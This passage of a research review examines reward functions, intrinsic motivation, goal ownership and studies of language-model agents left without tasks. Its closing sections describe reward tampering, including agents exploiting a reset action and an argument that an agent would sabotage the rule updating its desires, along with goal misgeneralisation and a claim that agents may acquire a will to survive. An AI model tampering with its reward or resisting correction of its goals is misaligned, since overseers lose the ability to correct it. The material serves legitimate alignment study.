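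If the first four axioms hold, such a repair always exists, because the designer can put the whole history into the state. But an agent choosing among three actions has about 3.5 billion possible action sequences after 20 steps. With its whole history in the state, it would never be in the same state twice, so it could not learn by repetition. The repair is practical only if a few variables capture everything relevant about the past. *Rewarding Behaviors* presents an algorithm that adds such variables automatically when someone describes the rewarded behaviour in temporal logic.

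Some motives break the other axioms, and then memory does not help. For example, a need with absolute priority breaks continuity. If no number of inspections can make up for even a tiny extra risk of a flat battery, there are no odds at which the agent is indifferent between risking the battery for more inspections and declining the gamble.

A limit on average risk violates independence. Suppose the robot should inspect as often as possible while keeping the chance of a flat battery at or below 5%. A bold plan yields 10 inspections with a 10% risk, and a cautious plan yields 6 with no risk. The cautious plan is better because the bold one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays at the charger. The bold plan now averages 5 inspections with a 5% risk, which is within the limit, and the cautious plan averages 3, so the bold plan is better.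 The coin toss changed both plans in the same way, so under independence it should not have reversed the preference.

The occupancy principle, the fourth view's single fixed objective, also violates independence. An occupancy agent is indifferent between always turning left and always turning right, but it prefers an even mixture of the two. Its objective can count as a reward only if the record of each step includes the probability with which the agent chose its action. A designer could go further and include the agent's whole policy in the state, but the hypothesis would then cover practically any ranking of policies and so rule out almost nothing.

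Another option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some set of Markov rewards. In the lamp task, one reward could count red lamps and another green ones, and a patrol would be acceptable if both counts were at least one per round. Bowling and colleagues respond that this additional power always requires giving up at least one axiom.

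The hardest case for the hypothesis is an agent whose ranking of the same outcomes changes. The hyperbolic discounter prefers a later reward of 8 to an earlier reward of 4 when both are far off, but prefers the 4 when it is imminent. This breaks the fifth axiom, because adding the same wait before both options reverses the preference. Adding a clock to the state and discounting each reward by its date, as judged from day 0, would represent the agent's original preference but not the reversal. An agent with that reward would stick to its original plan and take the 8.

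Bowling and colleagues answer evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. This works if a change of mind is a mistake, like dropping a plan to study. It is less convincing for an agent that acquires a new interest, because it isn't clear that the reward function should represent the agent's earlier preference ranking.

### What an agent can learn from the reward

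A reward that expresses a task perfectly may still be useless to an agent learning from it. Abel and colleagues deliberately leave learning aside. Singh and colleagues search for the reward function whose learners achieve the highest fitness, and show how much a reward that expresses the task can differ from one that helps an agent learn it. A trained agent can also end up with goals that differ from its reward, but that is a separate problem.

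In one experiment, the agent looked for worms in a grid of nine cells, arranged as three dead-end corridors. There was always a worm at the end of one corridor, but the agent could see it only when they were in the same cell. When the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The agent learned a model of its world and planned with it, but the model was built on the false assumption that the current observation contained everything relevant.

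Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

$$r = \beta_F\,(\text{1 if the agent has just eaten}) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second term is 0 for repeating an action immediately and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago. The averages below are over 200 environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
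|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The fitness-only reward matched the objective exactly, but the agent usually got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found some before. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating. This reward looks like curiosity, although the search selected it only for the number of worms eaten. It also supports the state-enlargement argument, because the agent's interest in a place fell with each visit and recovered with time, even though the reward was one fixed function of a state that included the agent's memory.

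In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues hid food in boxes and tried 54,000 reward functions. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function penalized a hungry agent less when a box opened (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). As a result, the agent played with the boxes while they were empty and had already learned to reach and open them when the food arrived.

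*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two agents that learned to meet several needs. One agent combined all its needs into a single reward and had one learner. The other agent was modular, with a separate learner for each need, and it combined the learners' estimates of how good each action was. The modular agent explored well, reached a stable internal state faster and maintained it better when conditions changed.

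A small example suggests why giving each need its own learner can help an agent adapt. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 5 for drinking and −3 for growing hungrier at the same time. A single learner receives the total, 2, and has to work out what produced it, while separate learners receive 5 for water and −3 for food. If the food later moves, only the food learner has to revise its estimates. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the journal version of the work, suggests that similar advantages may explain why writers have long described people as made up of several selves.

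Separate learners can also fail where a single one would succeed. Suppose an agent stands before two doors, one leading to food worth 10 and the other to water worth 10, and opening either door locks the other. At γ = 0.9, each learner values waiting at 9, because its estimate assumes that its own door will be opened next. If the agent adds up these estimates, waiting scores 18 and either door scores 10, so the agent waits forever. A single learner would value waiting at 9 and opening a door at 10, so it would open one. A single learner can also handle several needs, and the one in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) learned to regulate two resources. The results of Dulberg and colleagues therefore concern which design learns better under particular conditions, and do not show that one reward cannot express several needs.

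### Translating rewards into goals

The translation also works in the other direction. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, show how to rewrite any reward or value function as the distance between a goal and an outcome:

$$r(c,a) = -\lVert h(c) - f(a)\rVert^2 + e_c(c) + e_a(a)$$

The function h maps each context c to a goal that suits it, and f maps each action a to its outcome. The last two terms account for anything that depends only on the context or only on the action. The proof requires suitable features of contexts and actions, and covers at least all continuous functions.

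The patrol robot's reward for alternating gates has a simple translation. The robot's goal is −½ if it last inspected the east gate and +½ if it last inspected the west. The outcome of driving west is −½, and the outcome of driving east is +½. The translation also adds 1 to the reward. Going to the other gate then achieves the goal exactly and earns 1, while returning to the same gate misses it by 1 and earns 0.

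But the goals could also be at −1 and +1, the outcomes at −¼ and +¼, and the added constant 1.5625. The rewards would be the same, although the robot would now always fall short of its goal. Rolf and Asada acknowledge infinitely many such versions. They choose the one in which the extra terms contribute least to the reward, which is sensible but does not show that the agent represents that goal.

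The translation can still be useful. Rolf and Asada applied it to about 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page, where each action was choosing a news story to feature. With five-dimensional goals, their method chose stories that visitors clicked on more than 2.25 times as often as randomly chosen ones, as estimated from the logs. But featuring popular stories, without using goals, achieved 2.06 times the random click rate. Their method also must start from a value function when rewards are delayed, so it doesn't explain how an agent learns what a goal is worth.

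### A test

Since rewards and goals can each be translated into the other, researchers cannot settle the dispute by finding a description that fits past behaviour. They would need to choose the permitted state variables and the amount of memory in advance, fit a single reward function to an agent's behaviour, and use it to predict what the agent does in a new situation.

The new situation should let the agent influence its own future motives. Researchers could first train the patrol robot and check that it plans ahead, for example by making a detour to the charger that helps only later. They would then install a switch that locks the robot's current commitment, and let it learn what the switch does. A planner maximizing the reward for inspecting the gate it is committed to should use the switch, because a locked commitment is worth 10 and patrolling is worth about 3. If the robot plans for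 its battery but ignores the switch, that reward predicts the wrong behaviour. A model in which present motives control the robot's actions, but the robot does not plan how to influence its motives, would do better. A supporter of the reward hypothesis could still write a new reward that fits the result, but would have to show that it also predicts the result of the next experiment.

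## Whether a goal is the agent's own or was assigned to it

Even if a reward function predicts an agent's behaviour, we can't tell from that whether the agent's goals are its own or were assigned to it. Two robots could patrol the same gates in the same way, one because its designer listed the gates and the other because it learned to value them through experience.

### Goals from motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, distinguish an agent's own goals from assigned ones with a hierarchy of objects, agents and autonomous agents. An *object* is anything with abilities. It becomes an *agent* when it serves a goal, even someone else's, so a table is an agent while it holds up a computer. An *autonomous agent* also has motivations, from which it generates its own goals instead of only adopting them from others. A motivation is a desire or preference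 that does not specify a particular state of the world. Their example is greed, which can lead to the goal of robbing a bank.

Nothing could have a goal unless autonomous agents existed, because if every agent adopted its goals from another agent, the chain would never end.

Each motivation has a strength, which may be fixed or, like hunger, vary. To generate goals, the agent searches a store of known goals, works out how much each set of them would satisfy its present motivations, and adopts the best set. It uses the same calculation to decide which goals to drop. Other agents can't just assign it a goal, so they have to negotiate with it or persuade it.

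By this criterion, a riveting robot with motivations such as hunger and achievement is autonomous. The obvious objection is that someone else gave the robot those motivations. Luck and d'Inverno treat motivations as innate and give each agent a fixed range of them. The agent's goals also come from a store that it did not write. Di Paolo and Iizuka built an oscillator-driven agent to show that choosing goals is not enough for autonomy, but it would arguably meet this criterion if the oscillator were described as a motivation.

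People did not choose their hunger either. Most human motives come from evolution and upbringing, so if a motive had to be chosen to count as one's own, few human goals would qualify. The objection that an agent's motives were installed shows that the criterion for owning a goal is too generous, but it does not provide a better one.

### Three tests

Every goal has causes outside the agent, so a strict test of origin would count no goal as the agent's own. A graded test compares how much the goal would have changed if the designer had made other choices with how much it would have changed if the agent had had other experiences. The patrol robot's experience determines only which of two listed gates it heads for. Experience had more influence on the goals of Houbre and Pieters's robot arm, which practised pushing objects in directions it had found by chance, although its designers had decided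 that all its goals would be directions.

Another test is to remove the goal's payoff and see whether the agent still pursues it. This distinguishes terminal goals from instrumental ones, but it doesn't show whether the goal is the agent's own or was assigned to it.

One could also ask whether the agent can revise the goal, and by what standard. An assistant that drops a goal whenever its user says so is revising it by the user's standards. Luck and d'Inverno's agent revises its goals according to its own motivations but cannot revise those motivations. Some designers would deliberately build in that limit by locking the top layer of an agent's motivations.

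The tests give different answers in ordinary cases:

| | Did the agent produce the goal? | Does it outlast its payoff? | Can the agent revise it by its own standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot driving to the west gate | No | Yes, since visits never had a payoff | No |
| Thirsty animal heading for one of two wells | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a compulsion | Yes | Yes | Only with difficulty |
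| Employee who has come to love an assigned job | No | Yes | Yes |

Most people would say that the employee's goal is now their own but would hesitate to say the same of the compulsion. This suggests that revision matters more than origin and that persistence alone matters little. If motives can correct one another, an agent can revise its goals without appealing to a higher standard, which would itself need a source. For example, a person can reconsider their ambition in light of their friendships and later do the reverse, with neither always taking priority.

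### How a means becomes an end

Luck and d'Inverno cite Sloman, who developed a computational theory of motives, as observing that sometimes "a mere subgoal comes to be valued as an end". He attributed this to losing the information about why the subgoal mattered. A reinforcement learner that relies on stored values never has that information, because its estimate for a state records only how good the state has been, not why.

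Suppose the patrol robot's charger stops working, so that visits bring no reward and lead to nothing of value. With a learning rate α, each visit removes a fraction α of the stored value:

$$V_n = (1-\alpha)^n\,V_0$$

At α = 0.1, the charger still has 35% of its old value after ten unrewarded visits. If the robot always reaches the charger through a corridor, the corridor's value falls more slowly, because the robot updates it from the charger's value, which is also falling slowly. At γ = 0.9, the corridor keeps about 74% of its value after ten trips. The further a subgoal is from the payoff it once led to, the longer the robot appears to pursue it for its own sake.

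The robot may also stop learning before the charger's stored value reaches zero. Suppose that value starts at 5 and the best alternative is worth 2. A robot that always picks the higher value makes nine useless visits, which lower the charger's stored value to 1.94, and then stops going. Without more visits, the estimate stays at 1.94, so the robot goes back to the broken charger if the alternative later falls to 1.5.

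The goal can become permanently terminal only if reaching it is rewarding in itself. Molinaro and Collins propose that people experience achieving their current goal as a reward. If every visit to the broken charger brought an internal reward of 2.5, its stored value would settle at 2.5 instead of falling to 0, and the robot would never switch to the alternative worth 2. Singh and colleagues' search over reward functions made a similar change between lifetimes by turning novelty, a means to food, into a reward in itself.

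### Taking away the payoff in animals

Psychologists use *outcome-devaluation* experiments to test whether an animal still acts for the sake of an outcome. They train a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats. Finally, they return the lever but deliver no food. A rat that was pressing to get the food should press less straight away, because it knows that the lever produces food it no longer wants. A rat that relies on a stored value for pressing should carry on, because it has never pressed the lever and received the unwanted food. Rats usually press less after short training but often keep pressing after long training, which psychologists interpret as a habit.

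The broken charger is a case of *extinction*, where the agent receives no payoff and the stored value of visiting falls each time. Devaluation is more revealing because the stored value has not yet fallen at the first press, so any immediate change in behavior must come from knowledge of what the action leads to. The test can still mislead with a homeostatic learner. If hunger is part of its state and it has pressed the lever while full before, it has a separate, low value for pressing in that situation and would stop at once without predicting the outcome.

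A rat that presses a lever out of habit is no longer pressing it for the food, but few people would say that the rat has acquired a goal of its own. A more telling question is whether it would stop if it could weigh pressing against everything else it values. Researchers can't ask a rat this, but language-model agents write down reasons for what they do.

### Thirty hours on an island

A language model predicts how a text will continue. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop, where part of the output triggers actions and the results become part of the next input. Training on human writing gives the model a huge range of possible goals that no designer listed, so it is hard to establish where any particular goal came from.

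In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen copies of one such agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each. Each copy ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 inside an ordinary coding assistant. The island had raised platforms, the highest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. Every hour, the researchers restored the island and cleared the conversation, so the agent kept only its own files, including one for events and one for knowledge.

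The agents had no task. Each session began with the word "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to "continue doing whatever you want to do". A file described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring.

The agents built towers, climbed, laid out pictures and constellations, and adapted sports to the objects they had. One spent almost an hour spelling its name, Eko, with 31 cubes. It later used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. Eight of the thirteen reached the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Another agent never stepped onto a raised platform, and in 25 consecutive sessions it drew a figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. Some agents spent part of their time resting, answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

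In one episode relevant to revision, an agent celebrated 50 juggling cycles, then checked its record and found that it had caught the cube each time before the cube had really flown. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Nobody had asked it to juggle or told it what counted as a catch.

The agents knew that the hourly reset would erase whatever they built, and one took a farewell walk through a field of scattered blocks because they would soon be gone. Cloos and colleagues take such episodes as evidence that the agents acted for the activity's own sake, one of four signatures of play that they report. The structures had no later use, but practice could still improve the notes that the researchers had asked the agents to keep to guide their future behaviour.

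### Learning without a task

To test whether the agents had learned anything, Cloos and colleagues assigned each one four goals and allowed an hour per goal. They compared these agents with thirteen others that used the same model but had empty memory files.

| | After 30 hours on the island | Without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Most such towers by one agent | 16 | 6 |
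| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 | more than half |

If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the first row would occur by chance about 4% of the time. On the fourth goal, building the tallest possible tower, the two groups did about equally well.

The model did not change during the thirty hours, so any learning had to be in the files. The researchers checked this by deleting specific knowledge from three agents' files and running each edited copy five times per goal. The island started with enough cubes for two towers, but throwing the rock hard produced more cubes. One agent had discovered this and typically built six towers. After the researchers erased every mention of it from the agent's files, the agent typically built only two, while its scores on the other goals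 did not change. A second agent had wrongly concluded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted that belief.

The third agent had stored the fact that a block thrown during a jump flies much higher. Erasing this fact raised the agent's time to land a block on the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes, but the agent then placed more objects there, probably because it went back to carrying them up. The designers had not known that their simulator allowed these higher throws. Another language model had added the necessary rule while writing the island's code.

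Cloos and colleagues point out that these results count against the idea that the agents only replayed memorised text. But the researchers edited knowledge of techniques and measured success at goals they had assigned, so the results are only about how the agents reach goals. An agent could learn new ways of moving blocks while taking all its ideas of what to do with the blocks from human culture.

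After each reset, the thirteen agents differed only in the contents of their files. One agent drew in 25 consecutive sessions while the others did not keep up any such interest. This is unlikely to be chance, so the difference probably came from its files. Those files also contained a note that jumping was useless and that climbing was "a dead end". The note was wrong, since the other agents climbed by jumping, but it discouraged the agent from trying again, so the agent never found out. Drawing on the ground was one of the things it had left to do.

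If this reading is right, a failed jump led the agent to a belief that narrowed its goals, and those goals kept it from the experience that would have corrected the belief. The agent's history shaped what it pursued, which is what the graded version of the origin test measures. This case is also a poor example of revision, because the agent could not see that it had anything to revise.

### Taking away the instruction

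Cloos and colleagues call their instruction minimal, but in one caption they say they asked the agent "to be curious and to explore", so the agents might have been doing as they were told. To check, the researchers ran five more agents without the file describing the curious character and with a much shorter system prompt, the text that frames every session. They found no clear difference in the range of activities.

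This makes simple obedience less likely but does not rule it out. The automatic message about doing "whatever you want" was still there, as were the templates for the memory files, one of which included an instruction to record hypotheses along with what would confirm or refute them, which is close to asking for experiments. With five runs and a fixed list of activities, a moderate difference could also go unnoticed.

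Runs with other models provide better evidence. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 received the same description of a curious character but did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, none of the Kimi agents recorded a ground pattern, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. So the instruction alone was not enough to produce the behaviour. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the model, because each model ran inside a different coding assistant with its own default prompt.

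The scoring also has a weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the activities in its own transcripts, and a later Claude model judged how playful the various Claude agents were. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on each signature of play, but these scores add up over episodes, so they partly measure how much an agent did.

### Agents with only text to work on

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents only the ability to store notes and send messages to a human operator. The system prompt included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want". Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and fed each cycle's output into the next.

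He sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set up a project and worked through it. One agent recalled what it knew about ant colonies, invented a search algorithm with a "negative pheromone" that marks bad routes, wrote a program to test it, and listed four bugs in its own code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One predicted that it would begin the next cycle by writing to the operator, began instead by rereading its notes, and called the failed prediction an exciting discovery. In the remaining seven, the agent philosophised about its own nature.

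The pattern depended strongly on the model. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider had set the models' randomness at or near zero, which explains some of this consistency but not all of it, since Grok 4 showed all three patterns with its randomness at zero. The operator also contributed, as when one agent concluded that being finite gives existence meaning after the operator had mentioned being mortal.

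Szeider thinks training on human-written text is the most plausible explanation for all three patterns. The agent's surroundings probably matter too, since an agent with only a notebook and someone to talk to has few subjects more readily available than itself. By contrast, a later Claude Opus model on the island had cubes to work with and mostly stacked them.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) required their agent to write down a task for itself before each run and then try to solve it by reading and writing files. Over several runs, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter, and several programs that tested for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in the model's training data.

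The agent, which ran on Qwen3-4B, generated its own goals while running, but the instruction to generate them came from outside and their content came from textbook exercises. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often reread the same ones. When it failed to record a finished task, it proposed the same task again. If a user asked for something more novel, the next task improved, but the agent did not save the request and soon lost it. Qwen3-4B is very small by current standards, so these repetitive choices are weak evidence of what larger models would do.

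### The case that these systems want nothing

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari claimed at Davos in January 2026 that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". None of the agents in Szeider's runs tried to persist beyond its session or asked for more capabilities. This does not support Harari's claim, but it is only weak evidence against it because the agents had few means of doing so.

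Eric Drexler makes the fullest argument on the other side in *The Resource Frame* (2026), first published in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. Drexler argues that evolution selects whole organisms, and one that fails to maintain itself leaves no descendants, so survival underlies everything else an animal wants. Training instead adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, without rewarding the model's own continued existence. The default result is *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a prompt or a role.

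Drexler acknowledges that such systems can behave as if they had goals. They learn from the writings of people who want to live, acquire things and gain power, and they can reproduce those patterns in suitable contexts. He considers this different from having a drive, because a learned pattern depends on context and developers can modify it. His position is narrower than his original title suggests, because it concerns only drives at the foundation of a system. He accepts that other drives may arise from particular designs or uses.

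Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion from research on creativity. They argue that language-model agents have no intrinsic motivation, work only on external inputs and cannot even refuse to produce a response. They regard the curiosity rewards of reinforcement learning as an approximation of real interest, which would include choosing or reframing a task to enjoy it more. The island agents, however, appeared to reframe activities. They could not refuse to respond, but a full stop in reply to a request to continue is close to a refusal.

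The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, says that systems to which nobody puts a question "just sit there impassively until the end of time". The island study partly supports this. Its agents frequently ended their turns and waited, and without the hourly resets they became less active after a few hours and fell into idle loops. However, this may be an effect of the turn-based format, since developers train these models to hand the turn back to a user. A system that needs a prompt for every step could still have stable preferences about what to do when prompted.

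*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, on the forum LessWrong, suggests the more precise claim that language models have no preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or surrounding program tries to give them some. The island agents' coherence did depend on such a program, because their interests could survive a reset only in their files. But the program only gave them a way to remember their interests, and did not specify what those should be, such as drawing rather than climbing.

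Drexler's argument is convincing about survival. On the island, an agent that walked into the sea reappeared at its starting point, so its existence was never precarious, and enactive researchers would deny that it had any purposes of its own. The argument is less decisive about more modest goals. A person's interest in juggling did not evolve because juggling helps people survive, and like the agent's interest, it was learned from others and depends on context. If the interest can still be the person's own, then the agent's interest can't be ruled out as its own just because it was learned.

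Some writers expect AI systems to develop goals that nobody gave them and that don't come from human writing. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that minds that developers grow rather than craft will steer towards things that seem pointless and alien to people. Bowling and sailboats may seem pointless, but they are familiar to people, which is some evidence that present systems get their goals from human text when nobody assigns them any. This does not refute a prediction about more capable systems.

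### Controls that would separate the readings

The island agents may have had goals of their own, or they may have been re-enacting human text or obeying an instruction to be curious. These explanations overlap, since an agent could obey the instruction by re-enacting what curious people do, and an interest that began as imitation could become the agent's own. Re-enactment currently best explains which activities the agents chose, and their individual histories seem to explain why they diverged.

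To test whether the agents are just following instructions, researchers could vary the instructions instead of only removing them. Some agents would receive a file describing a character that is content to sit still, and others a file of the same length about something irrelevant. A neutral signal, such as the time of day, could replace the message asking them to continue, and the memory templates could leave out hypotheses. If the agents told to be content sitting still also built towers and invented games, obedience would be a poor explanation.

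To test for re-enactment, researchers could use a simple comparison. They would ask the same model to write a story about an AI that lives on such an island, then have people compare the stories with the real runs without knowing which is which. If the stories contained the same activities in similar proportions, even for the thirtieth hour, the model's knowledge of such stories would be enough to explain the agents' activities. Researchers could also replace the objects' names with arbitrary codes. The agents' observations contained the words "Spire", "Peak" and "Ring", which may suggest climbing and hoops before an agent has tried anything. Without those names, any climbing would have to come from the shape of the island.

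The memory edits could test whether an agent's goals come from its own history. Researchers would delete the record of an interest rather than a technique, or swap the files of the agent that drew and one that climbed, and then let the agents choose freely. If their goals come from the recorded history, each agent should take up the interest in the file it received. Another group would receive an invented history of a passion for building bridges. If agents took up the invented passion as readily as a real one, their goals would depend on the text in the file, whether or not they had lived through what it described, and anyone able to edit the file could assign them a goal.

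Researchers could also try a version of outcome devaluation. They could take an agent that had been building stairs to reach the Spire and start its next session with it already standing on top. If it then lost interest in stairs, they were only a means of getting there. If it climbed down and kept building them, researchers could point out that the stairs no longer led anywhere it needed to go, and see whether it gave a reason for continuing, changed its mind or merely agreed.

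Asking the agents directly whether their goals are their own would be less useful. Szeider had all six models rate, from 1 to 10, how much subjective experience the agent had in each of his 18 runs. Each model treated the run as its own past. One model could give a run a 1 and another could give the same run a 9. An agent's answer about its goals would probably depend just as much on which model was answering.

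## Why the motivation of a learning agent is hard to specify

The agents left on an island had no task, but most designers want an agent to pursue something in particular. The reward they write may leave out things they care about, or the agent may find a way to change the reward signal. The agent may also learn a goal that matches the reward only in the situations it trained in.

### Rewards that leave things out

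The patrol robot's reward covers only inspections and a flat battery, so the robot loses no reward by scratching a parked car. Because the robot discounts later rewards, it would scratch any number of cars to reach a gate one step sooner. A reward function assigns a number to every event, including those the designer forgot, so scratching a car gets a zero even though the designer never decided that cars don't matter.

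The designer can add a penalty for scratches, but then has to decide how many inspections a scratch is worth. Combining a task reward with an intrinsic reward raises the same question. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\bar r_t = R^E_t + \beta R^I_t$$

R^E is the task reward, R^I is the intrinsic reward, and β is a weight that designers typically tune by hand.

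A small change in β can reverse the best behaviour. Suppose the robot earns 1 per inspection and β for every camera image unlike any it has seen. It can patrol, or it can wander around the yard:

| | Inspections per hour | New images per hour | Total at β = 0.49 | Total at β = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 20 | 10 | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| Wander | 0 | 50 | 24.5 | 25.5 |

At 0.49 the robot should patrol all the time, and at 0.51 it should never patrol. Splitting its time is never better than sticking to the better option. A designer who monitored only the total reward would hardly notice the switch, because the best total rises smoothly from 24.9 to 25.5 while inspections fall from 20 an hour to none. In practice the yard would run out of new images and the robot would return to its gates, unless it found something like the noisy television.

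The best weight for the intrinsic reward can also change during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Feedback Graph for Lost-sales Inventory Control* (2024), larger weights tended to speed up an inventory-management agent's early learning but could make its final performance worse. Some methods therefore adjust the weight automatically. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) presents a method that learns the intrinsic reward itself, adjusting it to increase the task reward.

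In some tasks the weight makes no difference to the best behaviour. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for a task in which an agent has to reproduce a dictated sequence. Each additional correct symbol increases the task reward and can only add to a bonus for what the agent observes, so the two never conflict. The weight does matter for the patrol robot, because most of the images that are new to it are away from the gates.

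The best general solution is to stop trading the two rewards off against each other. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) requires the agent to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy would, and uses the intrinsic reward only to choose among policies that do. Under this rule, the robot should patrol regardless of the value of β. But nobody knows the best possible task reward until the task has been solved, so the method has to rely on estimates. It also gives priority to the task reward exactly as the designer wrote it, so it wouldn't stop the robot from scratching cars.

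Another option is to search for the weights. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents four homeostatic needs: to see new views, pick things up, put them down, and open or close doors and boxes. Each need had a weight, an amount by which the matching event relieved it, and a rate at which it grew back. Metoyer searched over these twelve numbers in 1,560 training runs on two puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. On a third puzzle not used in the search, the selected reward helped agents learn better than the task reward alone or a standard novelty bonus. But only 4 of 20 agents reliably solved that puzzle with the selected reward, while all 20 did with an earlier reward whose events Metoyer had tailored to it by hand.

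### Agents that change the signal

Metoyer then retrained agents with the selected reward on one of the original puzzles and gave half of them a free action that set all four needs to zero. The reward was the fall in the drive, so this action rewarded agents for relieving every need at once. The average success rate over training was 83% without the action and 14% with it. The search had never included such an action, so it had not selected for rewards that could withstand it.

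One reset at the start of an episode gave the agents all the reward they could get from their needs, about 0.64, and they could still have solved the puzzle afterward. They may have done poorly partly because only the need for new views grew back. After a reset, picking up a key or opening a door no longer brought the small rewards that had been guiding them. But they also did worse than agents that had only the task reward, so the habit of resetting probably interfered too.

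*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) divides it into three kinds. An agent may rewrite the code of its reward function, influence the people whose judgements train that function, or manipulate the information that the function receives, as Metoyer's agents did. The survey calls the first kind *wireheading*, although many writers use that word more broadly. The designer intends a reward R(s; θ*), with fixed parameters θ*, but the agent receives R(s; θₜ). If its actions can change θₜ, it may earn more by changing the parameters than by doing the task.

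Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a sufficiently clever reward learner would not necessarily seize control of its reward. He considers an agent that learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. This agent cannot look up the true reward of a future it only imagines, so it has to judge plans by what it has learned to value, which Byrnes calls its desires. A separate update rule adjusts the desires whenever the actual reward differs from the expected one. The whole system tends towards higher reward, but the part that makes plans pursues whatever it currently desires.

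Such an agent would want its reward signal only if the update rule had attached value to the signal itself, and Byrnes argues that it might not. Suppose someone learns as a child that eating candy brings a reward of 1, and later learns that candy produces this reward through certain signals in the brain. By then they already expect the reward, so the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the update rule attaches no value to the idea of those signals. Byrnes thinks an agent could still acquire a *weak* wireheading drive, a desire for more reward when other things are equal. He considers a *strong* one, in which nothing else matters, less likely, because the update rule will also have attached value to food, friendship and much else.

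This argument is convincing for an agent that has only learned about a shortcut. It is weaker once the agent has tried the shortcut, because the unexpected reward then produces a large error and the update rule gives credit to whatever the agent was doing. Metoyer's learner did not plan, and could discover the reset by trying actions. Byrnes's picture also has a problem, because an agent that judges everything by its current desires has a reason to stop the update rule from changing them. He expects such an agent to sabotage the rule by default.

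*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) offers the most systematic reply. It analyses when tampering becomes an instrumental goal and gives design principles that remove the incentive. One way is to have the agent judge any change to its reward by its current reward function. Suppose the patrol robot could alter its reward so that standing still earned 1 per step. Standing still would then earn more than patrolling, but it is worth 0 under the current reward function, so the robot has no reason to make the change. However, an analysis of incentives shows only what would be best for an agent. Metoyer's agents learned something worse than the best available behaviour, and removing an incentive does not rule that out.

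### Goals that matched the reward only in training

Even if a reward is correct and the agent can't tamper with it, the agent may learn to pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal, which excludes simple incompetence.

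In the best-known experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a video game where it ran past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze likewise went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, which had learned to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

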